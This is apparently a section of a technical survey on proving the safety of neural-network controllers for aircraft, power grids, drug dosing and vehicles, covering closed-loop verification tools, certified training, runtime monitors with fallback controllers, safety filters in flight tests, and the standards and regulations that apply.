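The refutations at the two highest descent rates provide little evidence about the networks, because no advisory could have kept the separation above 100 feet when the aircraft starts 129 feet above the other. The refutation at 22.5 feet per second is more informative, because a firm climb would have maintained that separation. Even there, breaking the specification does not mean a near collision, because the encounter begins 25 seconds before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation and the specification covers only the first ten seconds.

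The proofs also don't cover a pilot who responds firmly to one advisory and weakly to the next, as a real pilot may, because neither of the two simulated pilots behaves this way.

### Treating all the steps as one formula

Enclosures grow partly because a tool that draws a new box at every step discards information about how the states inside it arose. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that avoids some of this loss by joining copies of the network and the plant for all the time steps into one formula. Where simple boxes are too loose, CLIPPER bounds later states directly in terms of the starting state.

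CLIPPER then applies branch and bound to the whole formula. It can split on individual units, as usual, and on the plant's state partway through, for example on whether a vehicle's heading at step 15 is above or below some value. With the same number of splits, this made the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the competition's 2025 tasks, with plants that move in discrete steps. They count ten of the 12 tasks as solved by CLIPPER and eight by CORA, but CLIPPER's ten include four with false specifications, where a tool only had to compute a reachable set. Of the eight true specifications, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. CLIPPER improves much more on its direct predecessors. On a simple vehicle model, it took 79 seconds, while they took 66 minutes and four and a half hours. CORA took 13 seconds. No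 tool in this comparison solved the docking or quadrotor tasks.

### Proofs from control envelopes

A guarantee that lasts five or even 40 seconds is of limited use to a driver. Teuber and colleagues note that a cruise controller's safety must not depend on the length of the trip, and they remove the time limit by splitting the proof into two parts.

The first part concerns the plant and a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the permitted commands in each state. Suppose a car is 22 metres behind another, is closing in at 10 metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop closing in. If it coasts for a second, 12 metres remain, which is enough, so the envelope permits coasting. If it instead accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for that second, 11 metres remain but it needs 14.4, so the envelope forbids accelerating. A proof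 assistant can prove once that any controller obeying such a rule never causes a collision, however long the trip.

The second part is to prove that, in every state the first proof covers, the network's command is one the envelope permits. This is a task for a network verifier and doesn't require following the plant through time. Envelopes usually contain nonlinear terms, such as the squared speed above, which most network verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues approximate these terms with linear pieces and then check each apparent counterexample exactly. They call the method for combining the two parts VerSAILLE.

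They applied it to larger versions of the aircraft networks, with 270 ReLU units each, for encounters with an aircraft in level flight. The analysis covered relative heights up to 8,000 feet and times from 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. When the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", the networks' next advisories were safe. For each of the six other previous advisories, the analysis found unsafe next advisories, in up to 49,428 separate regions of the input space. In one example, the network issued an advisory to climb and then reversed it, which led to an avoidable near collision six seconds later.

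These failures are more serious than those in the competition, because a better advisory would have prevented the near collision. The two positive results also have limits. The analysis leaves out the advisory "clear of conflict", and a less thorough search found failures after all eight advisories when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division for a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. The rule is that the current concentration in the blood plus the peak the new dose would add must not exceed the toxic limit. A network verifier checks that the network follows the rule, and a proof in the proof assistant Rocq shows that following it keeps the concentration within the limit for any number of doses. The proof covers overdoses but not whether the treatment works,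 since a network that never gave any drug would also pass.

### Learned grid controllers with a stability proof

Designers of grid controllers often prove stability for a class of controllers and then restrict the network to that class. For example, the one-variable plant's next deviation is 1.2x + u, where x is the present deviation and u is the controller's output. If u always lies between −0.2x and −2.2x, the next deviation is smaller in magnitude than the present one, and V = x² falls. Any network whose output stays between those two lines therefore stabilises the plant, so designers don't have to analyse its individual units.

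*Absolute stability theory* extends this idea to plants with many variables. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) applies the theory to a small grid with diesel generators and wind turbines. A network in each turbine learns to imitate an optimal controller, subject to Lyapunov conditions that guarantee stability. In simulations on a 33-node grid, the turbines kept the frequency within its safety limits under different disturbances.

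*Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (Yu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) starts from a frequency controller already known to be stable and lets neural networks adjust it only in ways that, under mild conditions, preserve the stability proof. The networks improve how the system recovers from a disturbance, for example by reducing how far the frequency drops.

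Earlier stability proofs for voltage control required each controller to use only readings from its own bus. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (Yuan, Feng et al., 2025) extends the proof to controllers that share readings over any communication network. The extra information loosens the restrictions on the controllers, and it improved their performance in simulations of a university microgrid.

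The evidence from all three studies comes from simulation, but the approach suits grids well. The proof depends on a few limits on the network's response, so it can cover far larger networks than the competition's tools can. Proving that a grid is stable with correct readings does not show how far false readings could push it. That requires a separate bound, like the 1.4ε in the example.

### The proof is about a model

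The main objection to all these results is that they concern equations rather than the physical plants where accidents happen. Vancomycert models the body as a single well-mixed volume, although Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models exist. In the competition's model, the aircraft reacts to every advisory within the same second.

Even the choice of time steps can change whether a specification holds. Akinwande and colleagues replaced smooth motion with short straight moves, as the competition's organisers recommend for tools that work in discrete steps. Three specifications that other tools had proved for smooth motion were false under this approximation, including the one for the single pendulum. Straight moves overshoot a curved path, and the error can build up. For a frictionless oscillation with a period of about six seconds, steps of a tenth of a second make the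 swing 28% too large after 50 steps.

The usual remedy is to prove the property for a whole family of plants. Suppose we know only that the growth factor of the one-variable plant lies between 1.1 and 1.3. Under u = −0.7x, the deviation shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6 of its size at each step, so the proof that V = x² decreases holds for every plant in the family.

Here the uncertainty barely weakens what can be proved, but it matters more when the actuator is limited to 1 unit. The largest deviation from which the plant is certain to return then drops from 5 to 3.3, because 1.3x − 1 is less than x only below that value. If the growth factor is exactly 1.2 but an unknown force can push the plant by up to 0.2 at each step, the limit drops to 4, and the plant may never settle within 0.4 of its target. For growth factors of 1.7 and above, no return can be proved because the controller no longer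 brings the plant back.

Model error also makes the computation harder, because it adds inputs for the verifier to split and widens the enclosure at every step. This may be why the competition includes so little of it. Of the 12 plants, only the simple vehicle has an error term in its equations. The error is at most 0.0001, and JuliaReach treated even this small error as an unknown constant instead of letting it vary over time.

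Someone also has to justify the limits on the model's error. In the Iberian blackout, for example, many generators had protection settings that broke the rules, so a model based on the rules would have kept them connected when they actually switched off. An error of that kind is far outside any small allowance around the normal equations.

The objection is valid, but it applies equally to proofs about hand-written controllers, which engineers have relied on for decades. A proof also changes testing, because developers then have to measure how far the plant departs from its equations rather than wait for rare failures of the whole system. Every step of normal operation provides such a measurement, but these measurements reveal little about states that the plant seldom visits.

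### Cameras and other rich sensors

In the cases so far, the controller receives the plant's state, perhaps with a small error. In a car or an aircraft with a camera, the controller receives an image instead, and a complete proof would need a formula for the image in every possible state, including the light, the weather and the dirt on the lens.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume that the network's estimate equals the true state plus an error within fixed limits. They work backwards from the failure states to find every state from which some sequence of permitted errors leads to failure. From any other state, the system is safe for the chosen time.

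In one example from Lin and colleagues, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates its position and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing. They measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator. If the errors stay within limits wide enough to cover 99.68% of those measured, the aircraft provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds. With limits that cover 99.7%, the proof fails for the original controller but succeeds for other settings found with their method.

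The remaining 0.32% is about one image in 300, so an aircraft would often encounter such errors. But a single bad image seldom matters, and the proof holds even if the error takes its most harmful permitted value at every moment. The larger uncertainty is whether errors on simulated images resemble those on a real runway in the rain.

In a second example, a rover drives in the dark, and its position error grows until it turns on its headlights. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each of many starting states. The runs missed many unsafe states that the backward calculation found. The calculation can also be more precise than an enclosure. In a simplified version of the task, a tool that uses boxes found an unsafe set larger than the backward calculation's, 1.9 times as large for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times for 2.5 seconds.

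However, the method stores a value for every point of a grid over the state space. About a million points were enough for the three variables of the taxiing aircraft. The competition's quadrotor has 12 variables and would need about 10²⁴ points at the same resolution.

A fixed limit on the error suits some sensors much better than others. In a power grid, physical equations link each reading to the state, so engineers can calculate how a meter's error affects an estimate. A camera can fail to show an object at all. If a car's software may overlook the vehicle ahead, the error in the estimated gap can be as large as the camera's whole range, and no controller that lets the car move at a useful speed is safe under an error that large. A smaller limit makes a safety proof possible, but only by assuming that the software never overlooks a vehicle.

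## How can design and supervision reduce what must be proved?

If a verifier cannot prove a network safe, the designer can change the network or limit what it can do. Some training methods make a network easier to verify, and some network structures guarantee a property whatever values the weights take. A supervising component can overrule dangerous commands, so that most of what must be proved is about the supervisor rather than the network.

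### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. Robust training tries to reduce the largest loss that any permitted change to an example could cause. Calculating this largest loss exactly is as hard as verifying the network, so developers estimate it.

*Adversarial training* searches for a harmful change to each example and trains on the changed version. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains that this underestimates the worst-case loss, because the search may miss the most harmful change. *Certified training* instead uses bound propagation to compute an upper bound on that loss and minimises the bound, which may be far above the actual worst-case loss.

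Suppose a classifier gives a safe state a score of 0.3, and the label changes if the score falls below zero. During adversarial training, a search finds an input change that lowers the score to 0.1, but the true worst case is −0.05, so the search misses a wrong label. Bound propagation might guarantee only that the score stays above −0.4. Certified training would keep adjusting the weights until this lower bound was positive, even if the true worst case had become positive long before.

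The certified loss falls when the network becomes less sensitive, but also when it becomes easier to bound, for example because more of its units stay on or stay off throughout the box. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the best results depend on being able to tune the loss between the low and high estimates. The best certified models still lose more accuracy in exchange for robustness than adversarially trained models, which have no guarantee.

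Ladner and colleagues list six image classifiers trained with a mixture of this kind. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The wide networks have the same layers as the standard ones but more units in each.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and proved robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
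|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The 83.5% and 66.0% figures belong to the same network, and the gap between them is the share of images that it labels correctly but for which α,β-CROWN could not prove the label stable. The accuracy lost to certified training is the difference between 83.5% and the well over 90% that ordinary networks achieve on these photographs. This loss rises steeply with the size of the permitted change. At 8/255, the network labels only 57.2% of unchanged images correctly.

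The proved shares are also lower limits, because some of the undecided images may be robust. For changes of 2/255, the true share could be as high as 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wide one, so the wide network might be more robust.

A grid classifier has far fewer inputs than an image classifier and may lose much less accuracy when trained for robustness. In Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's 9-bus experiment, retraining on adversarial examples even raised accuracy on ordinary test data.

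Training also affects how long a closed-loop proof takes. Sasaki and colleagues included two controllers, each with two layers of 64 units, for a robot that must avoid an obstacle and be at its goal after six seconds. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other, the robust controller, was trained on sets of states instead of single states. CORA proved both safe, but it took 412 seconds for the ordinary controller, whose starting set it had to split repeatedly, and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. A single task can't show whether this 180-fold speedup is typical.

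### Repairing a controller from its counterexamples

When a verifier finds a counterexample, developers can add it to the training data with the correct answer, retrain the network and verify it again. But retraining can change every weight, so it may break something that worked before, and the cycle may never end.

In a control loop, the wrong command may also come long before the failure. A car that is already too close and too fast will crash whatever the controller does next, so correcting the last command does not help. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that searches backwards from the failure for the command to change. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and give one fixed command in each.

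ReachECO follows boxes of possible states forward until one would become unsafe, then tries other commands in that box's cell. If none works, it goes back a step and looks for commands that stay safe for one step longer. Different failures may require different commands in the same cell, so the method must also find a combination that resolves every failure. It then changes only the affected cells and recalculates from the earliest step the change could influence.

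Kresse and colleagues proved that the procedure always ends, though it may return "unknown", and that any repair it accepts is safe for the modelled plant. It repaired unsafe controllers in simulations of car following, spacecraft docking and two-dimensional driving. The method depends on the cells, because changing one weight in an ordinary ReLU network can alter the command in many states.

### Building the guarantee into the structure

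A designer can also write the controller's formula so that no choice of weights breaks the guarantee. For the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), let N(x) be the output of any neural network, and let

u = −1.2x − 0.9·tanh(N(x))·x.

Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the next deviation, −0.9·tanh(N(x))·x, is at most 90% of the size of the present one. The plant therefore settles whatever the network's size or weights, and training affects only how well it settles. The guarantee still depends on the plant's equation. If the growth factor were 1.4 instead of 1.2, the deviation could grow by up to 10% per step.

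A network's structure can also guarantee monotonicity. If a ReLU network has no negative weights, its output can never fall when an input rises, so nobody has to search for violations. However, such a network cannot represent a quantity that first rises and then falls.

Another approach is to correct the network's output. Suppose a network schedules two generators at 60 and 45 megawatts when demand is 100. The closest pair that adds up to 100 is 57.5 and 42.5. This correction is called a *projection* onto the allowed set, and it is quick to compute when the conditions are linear. The full power-flow equations are nonlinear, so finding the closest allowed point may take almost as long as the optimisation the network was meant to replace. A projected schedule can also be needlessly expensive, because projection makes the schedule feasible but does not minimise its cost.

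*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists rounding the inputs to a limited set of values as a simpler option for small systems. Five inputs with 20 possible values each give 3.2 million combinations, which a computer can test in full, but 100 inputs would give about 10¹³⁰, which is too many to test.

Designers can also train a controller and its certificate together. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) does this for a quadrotor model with ten state variables. The certificate shows that any two flight paths move closer together at an exponential rate. A simple check would involve more than 10³⁰ matrices, but a known theorem reduced the number to 1,024, few enough to check during training. In under ten minutes, the method produced a controller, a certificate and a region of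 states in which the certificate holds. The certificate does not show that the quadrotor stays inside this region, which needs a separate argument.

### A monitor with a fallback controller

The *Simplex* design leaves the learned controller unchanged and adds a simpler fallback controller that has been proved safe. It also adds a runtime monitor that selects which controller's command reaches the plant.

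The one-variable plant with an actuator that delivers at most 1 unit shows how this works. Deviations above 4.5 are unsafe, and the fallback applies −0.7x as far as the actuator allows. The loop then repeats four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command u.
2. The monitor predicts the next deviation, 1.2x + u.
3. If the prediction lies between −4 and 4, the monitor passes the command on.
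4. If not, the fallback's command goes to the actuator instead.

The barrier certificate h = 16 − x² already shows that the fallback keeps the plant within 4 if it starts within 4. The plant therefore never exceeds 4, even if the learned controller chooses its commands at random. The proof does not depend on the network, so the network can be of any size. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the aim as preventing any remaining surprises in the learned component from affecting safety.

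The designer must still prove that the monitor predicts correctly, that the fallback works from every state the monitor allows, and that the switch happens in time. Timing can restrict the system severely. Suppose the monitor makes no prediction and switches only after the deviation has passed some limit. In the worst case, the learned controller pushes the plant outwards with full force just before the switch. The limit can then be at most 2.9 if the plant is to stay within 4.5. If switching takes one step longer, the maximum drops to 1.6. With two extra steps it drops to 0.5, and with three no limit is low enough to keep the plant within 4.5.

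The fallback may be hard to prove safe in advance, especially if it is itself a complex controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this proof. Before accepting a command, the monitor predicts the resulting state and checks a complete sequence of fallback commands from there. If the sequence is safe, the monitor stores it and accepts the command. Otherwise, the plant follows the sequence stored at the previous step. Even a neural network can then serve as the fallback, but the check must finish within one control step.

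A safe fallback is easier to find for a car, which can usually brake to a stop, than for a power grid, which has to keep running. A fallback that is safe for one device may also do harm when many devices use it at once, as the protective disconnections did in the Iberian blackout. Thousands of learned battery controllers with identical monitors could all switch to their fallbacks in the same second, so someone also has to study how the grid would respond.

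### Changing a command as little as possible

A fallback can interfere more than necessary. Suppose the deviation is 3.5 and the learned controller proposes +0.5, which would increase the deviation to 4.7. The fallback would command −1 and reduce it to 3.2. A *safety filter* instead picks the permitted command closest to the proposed one, here −0.2, which brings the deviation to exactly 4.

The filter leaves the learned controller more freedom but lets the plant run up to the limit, where model errors matter more. If the growth factor is actually 1.3, the filtered command leads to 4.35 and the fallback command leads to 3.55.

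Filters also differ in the safety claims they support. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that hold for a simplified model, guarantees that hold for disturbances up to a stated size, and good results on real hardware. It warns against calling all three "safe" without saying which one applies.

### Results from flight tests

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2024 test of a filter on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. The filter continually simulates an escape manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, from the aircraft's current state. It then blends the pilot's command with the manoeuvre's. The manoeuvre's share is e^(−βh), where h is the smallest safety margin along the simulated path and the designers choose β. With β = 1, the share is 5% at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1, and 100%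 at zero.

A human pilot tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. The jet never crossed the altitude limits or the boundary of its permitted airspace. It exceeded the 4 g acceleration limit by fractions of a g because the real actuators behaved in more complex ways than those in the model. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the filter.

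The tests show that a filter can work on a fast aircraft with a greatly simplified model. But 14 successes in 14 attempts rule out only failure rates above about one in five, with 95% confidence. The filter supervised a person rather than a neural network, though its calculations do not depend on where the commands come from.

There is more experience with the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which is older and has no learned parts. When it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls it up. It entered service in 2014, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) credits it with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. This is strong evidence for monitors with fallbacks in general, at least where the danger is as easy to define as hitting the ground.

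Supervision of learned components has also been demonstrated in flight. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance system from Collins Aerospace and Boeing in which a monitor predicts the other aircraft's path, compares it with the plans from a neural network and a backup planner, and selects one of the plans. The scenarios included a moving storm and a deliberately defective network, which tests the monitor much harder than a good network would. Cofer gives no success rates.

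### What the supervisor can see

If the sensor in the one-variable example sticks at zero, the learned controller, the monitor and the fallback all receive the same wrong reading, and nothing stops the plant from drifting away. *Towards Safe World Models* makes the same point about a filter that shares a corrupted camera stream or map with the planner it supervises. Adding a second program that uses the same input helps little, but a different kind of sensor may reveal the error.

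If the error has a known maximum, the supervisor can assume the worst case within that limit. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares two ways of doing so for small delivery drones with unreliable satellite positioning. Each simulation had about 65 drones, and a neural network on each one chose every second whether to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. An attacker shifted reported positions by up to 60 metres and speeds by up to 2 metres per second to hide approaching traffic. Two drones coming within 100 metres of each other counted as a near-collision.

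The first filter checked the network's commands against the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the readings. It did not measurably change the number of near-collisions. The second filter gave the network this worst-case situation as its input and left its commands alone. This reduced near-collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per simulation, averaged over all levels of interference.

With perfect signals, there were eight near-collisions in 100 simulations with the second filter, compared with two without a filter. This difference could be due to chance, but an even more pessimistic setting also made results worse when the signals were good, so unwarranted caution may do harm.

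Zongo and Wei explain that the network had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, and that a filter looking only one step ahead interfered with those resolutions. They add that only the command filter comes with a formal guarantee, which a regulator might require. The guarantee was of little use in these simulations, perhaps partly because the filter assumed that the other drone would hold its speed. The results show that a filter can satisfy its own condition at almost every step without making the system safer, though they do not show that command filters are useless in general.

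The supervisor can also be a learned component. Georgia Tech is developing a neural network that estimates grid security from demand and generation data, and a protocol that holds back any command the network flags as harmful until a human operator or a second automated system has confirmed it. The network needs no map of the grid, so it could catch errors that come from a corrupted map. But its estimates would be wrong if the demand data were false, and since it is a neural network, someone has to verify it too. A field demonstration with the utility Marietta Power is still to come, and no error rates are available.

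### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs checks whether the current input resembles the training data. The simplest version checks that each measurement lies within the range seen in training. Others measure the distance to the nearest training example, or compare several separately trained networks and raise an alarm when their outputs disagree.

The useless network from the earlier example learned from deviations between −0.1 and 0.1 and always outputs zero. A range check would have detected when the deviation passed 0.1, and the monitor could then have handed over to a fallback. But a range check tests each measurement separately, so it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. It also misses most adversarial examples, because they change each measurement so little.

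When unfamiliar states are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a grid classifier runs every five minutes and encounters 20 unfamiliar states a year. A detector that catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary states would produce 18 correct alarms and about 1,050 false ones a year. Operators would get about three alarms a day, and fewer than one in 50 would be correct. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it would also make the detector miss more unfamiliar states.

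Most evidence from real systems concerns missed detections, such as Tesla's late or missing camera warnings and the faulty inputs that ERCOT's data checks failed to catch. Neither case provides a miss rate, because nobody knows how many dangerous situations occurred in total while the checks were running.

Developers can reduce the need to detect unfamiliar conditions by training on a wider range of them. Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, found that their learned controller matched a conventional one but did not cope well enough with unfamiliar conditions. They therefore varied the simulated spacecraft's behaviour during training, within a range fixed in advance. When the range is fixed, a monitor can also check whether the real spacecraft's behaviour falls within it.

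Moving from a simulator to a real plant always brings some unfamiliar conditions. *LeLaR* (2025) reports the first successful in-orbit test of a learned controller for pointing a satellite. The controller was trained entirely in simulation. The satellite, InnoCube, also has a conventional controller, which the researchers tested under the same conditions for comparison. Keeping a conventional controller on board also provides a fallback.

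### Handing over to a human

A person can serve as the fallback only if they have enough time to understand the situation and act. Drivers in simulator experiments usually take a few seconds to respond to a takeover request, and some take much longer. A car at 90 kilometres an hour covers 75 metres in three seconds, so an alarm just before a crash comes too late. In the Iberian blackout, operators had about 21 seconds to respond.

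A handover works better if the person taking over is already involved. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes an aircraft in which a safety pilot watches throughout and can take control at any time. The network's commands first pass through a safety filter. A separate monitor switches to the pilot's commands if the aircraft's position breaks a limit. But the crew can turn the filter off or change its settings, so a crew mistake could remove one layer of protection.

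In NASA's drone tests, Ancel et al. (2024) kept the safety layer independent of the autopilot and let it start an emergency manoeuvre either automatically or through the pilot. The automatic option matters most when the pilot is on the ground and sees the danger late.

Georgia Tech's protocol holds a suspicious command until someone confirms it, which avoids part of the timing problem. This suits a routine order to disconnect a power line. In an emergency, though, the correct command may look just as unusual, and waiting for an operator could cause the damage the protocol is meant to prevent.

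### What remains valid after a change

A proof covers one version of a network and one model of the plant. Developers retrain networks, and plants age or gain new equipment, so someone has to determine which results still apply.

| What changes | What lapses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Test results and proofs about the old network, alone or in its loop | Guarantees from the structure, and the proof for the monitor and fallback |
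| The plant | Proofs about the loop, including those for the monitor and fallback, unless they allowed for the change | Proofs about the network's outputs, though the specification may now be wrong |
| The sensors or surroundings | Measured error rates, alarm thresholds, and proofs that assumed smaller errors | Proofs for inputs and errors within the stated limits |
| The monitor or fallback | The safety proof for the supervised loop | Proofs about the network alone |

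Some loop proofs can still hold after retraining if they allowed for a margin of error. The power converter's controller tolerated command errors of up to 0.1, so a verifier would only have to show that a retrained network's commands stay within 0.1 of that controller's over the whole operating range. If the verifier can't show this, the developers have to repeat the full proof. Robust training helps here because a proof that takes 2.3 seconds can run after every update.

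The X-62A shows how supervision makes frequent updates easier. Edwards Air Force Base reports that developers changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during 21 test flights and progressed to simulated dogfights against a piloted F-16 less than a year after installing the first AI agents. According to the aviation news site The Air Current, the aircraft's core safety system, which dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, stayed the same. Checking every new version as thoroughly as the safety system was checked would have taken far longer. However, this approach depends on those limits being well chosen, and the tests took place under tight restrictions.

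A change in the plant is more dangerous because it can make the supervisor wrong without any visible sign. Suppose wear raises the growth factor of the one-variable plant from 1.2 to 1.3. The monitor still permits deviations of up to 4, but the fallback can now bring the plant back only from deviations below 3.3. Starting from a deviation of 4, the plant moves to 4.2, 4.46 and then 4.8, which exceeds the safety limit of 4.5 even though the fallback is working at full force.

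A monitor can detect such a change by comparing each new reading with the one it predicted from the previous reading and command. If readings can be wrong by up to ε, the two can differ by as much as 2.2ε even when the plant is unchanged, so the alarm threshold must be at least 2.2ε to avoid false alarms. The wear adds a difference of 0.1x, which is certain to trigger the alarm only when x exceeds 44ε. If ε = 0.01, that is a deviation of 0.44, long before there is any danger, but if ε = 0.1, it is 4.4, when the fallback can no longer bring the plant back. In the second case, the engineer would need better sensors or would have to plan for the wear from the start, by setting the monitor's limit at 3.3 and using the higher growth factor in its predictions.

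## What do standards, regulators and laws require?

None of the binding rules described below requires a mathematical proof about a neural network. The most specific advice on robustness and verification is in voluntary standards, while the laws require documentation, testing and supervision in general terms. Most of these rules impose greater duties when a component acts on its own instead of advising people.

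### Binding rules, guidance and drafts

Committees of engineers write standards, and a company has to follow one only if a contract, a regulator or a law requires it. Guidance from government agencies is usually voluntary too. The main example for infrastructure is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Operational technology* means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote the guidance together.

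| Document | Status | Evidence on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, functional safety in general | Voluntary standard | Documented development and tests, with formal proof as an option |
| IEC 61511, process industry | Voluntary standard | Nothing specific to neural networks |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, functional safety and AI | Guidance (2024) | A method for choosing evidence |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its successor | Draft as of 2025 | Would turn the guidance into requirements |
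| ISO/IEC 24029-2, neural network robustness | Voluntary standard (2023) | Formal methods |
| ISO/PAS 8800, road vehicles | Voluntary specification (2024) | A documented safety argument, with tests and monitoring |
| EASA's learning assurance, aviation | Guidance (2024), formal proposal (2025) | Records of data and training, tests, evidence of stable outputs |
| ED-324/ARP6983, aviation | Draft as of 2025 | A documented development process |
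| NERC reliability standards, North American grid | Binding in the US | Records of tests and changes, nothing specific to neural networks |
| NERC's white paper on machine learning in real-time operations | Guidance | None that NERC can enforce |
| CISA's principles | Guidance (2025) | Staged tests, logs and a fallback |
| New York's order on utilities' AI | Binding (2026) | A list of uses and internal policies |
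| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but not yet applicable to high-risk systems | Documentation of "appropriate" accuracy and robustness |

### Functional safety standards

IEC 61508 grades its recommendations for software techniques by safety integrity level (SIL). The 2010 edition recommends formal proof at SIL 2 and SIL 3 and "highly recommends" it at SIL 4. Even at SIL 4, engineers may omit the proof if they justify doing so. The same edition advises against using AI for fault correction from SIL 2 upwards. That advice concerns programs that repair faults during operation, so it doesn't settle whether a neural network may compute a command.

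IEC 61511 covers *safety instrumented systems*, which are separate sensors, logic and valves that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. According to Fink and colleagues, the standard does not consider neural networks in these systems. An assessor therefore has no clauses to judge a network by, although the standard does not ban them. A cautious company would probably use the network for ordinary control and keep hand-written logic for the emergency shutdown.

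TR 5469 fills part of this gap by sorting uses of AI according to their influence on safety. Level A1 covers AI that is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically, and level A2 covers AI in such a system that cannot. Level B covers AI that engineers use only during development. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI that designers have separated well enough to prevent any effect.

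Level C is easy to underestimate. Suppose a hand-written controller lets a voltage reach a protective relay's limit once a year, and the relay fails to act one time in 1,000. The protection then fails about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller reaches the limit ten times a year, the protection fails about once in 100 years, even with the same relay.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but other methods can show that the system has the required properties. No adequate methods are known for Class III. A small network that a verifier can handle might belong in Class II, and a very large network that processes camera images perhaps in Class III. A network's class can therefore change as verifiers improve.

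Fink and colleagues report that TR 5469, ISO/PAS 8800 and the ISO/IEC 24029 series all recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. They also describe a common way to write the specification. A safety engineer first sets a requirement based on a risk analysis, for example that a temperature must never exceed 60 °C. A control engineer then turns it into exact limits on the plant, and a formal-methods specialist writes these limits as a formula for a verifier. The three often have to repeat the process, partly because they use different technical languages.

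ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to use formal methods to assess properties such as the stability of an output within a stated set of inputs. It sets no pass mark and no general value for ε, the largest input change considered, so a developer could follow it carefully and prove robustness only against changes too small to matter.

### Vehicles and aircraft

ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for machine learning to the car industry's existing safety standards. Developers must derive safety requirements for the learned component, show that the data suit those requirements, test the component and keep monitoring it on the road. They must combine this evidence into a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A *publicly available specification* (PAS) is a provisional document that ISO must turn into a full standard or withdraw within six years.

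Manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars, and no federal agency approves the driving software before sale. The regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and order recalls afterwards, as in its investigation of Tesla's FSD. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it.

Aviation authorities examine the development process much more closely. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, uses the term *learning assurance* for evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training. Its 2024 guidance covers each stage, from collecting data to checking the final program on the aircraft's computer. Developers must also show that the network works on data it has not seen and that its output stays stable when the input changes slightly. Formal methods are one way to show this.

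EASA's guidance divides systems by role. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems team up with a person, and Level 3 systems act with little or no supervision. The guidance covers only the first two levels. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, but it creates no duties until EASA adopts it.

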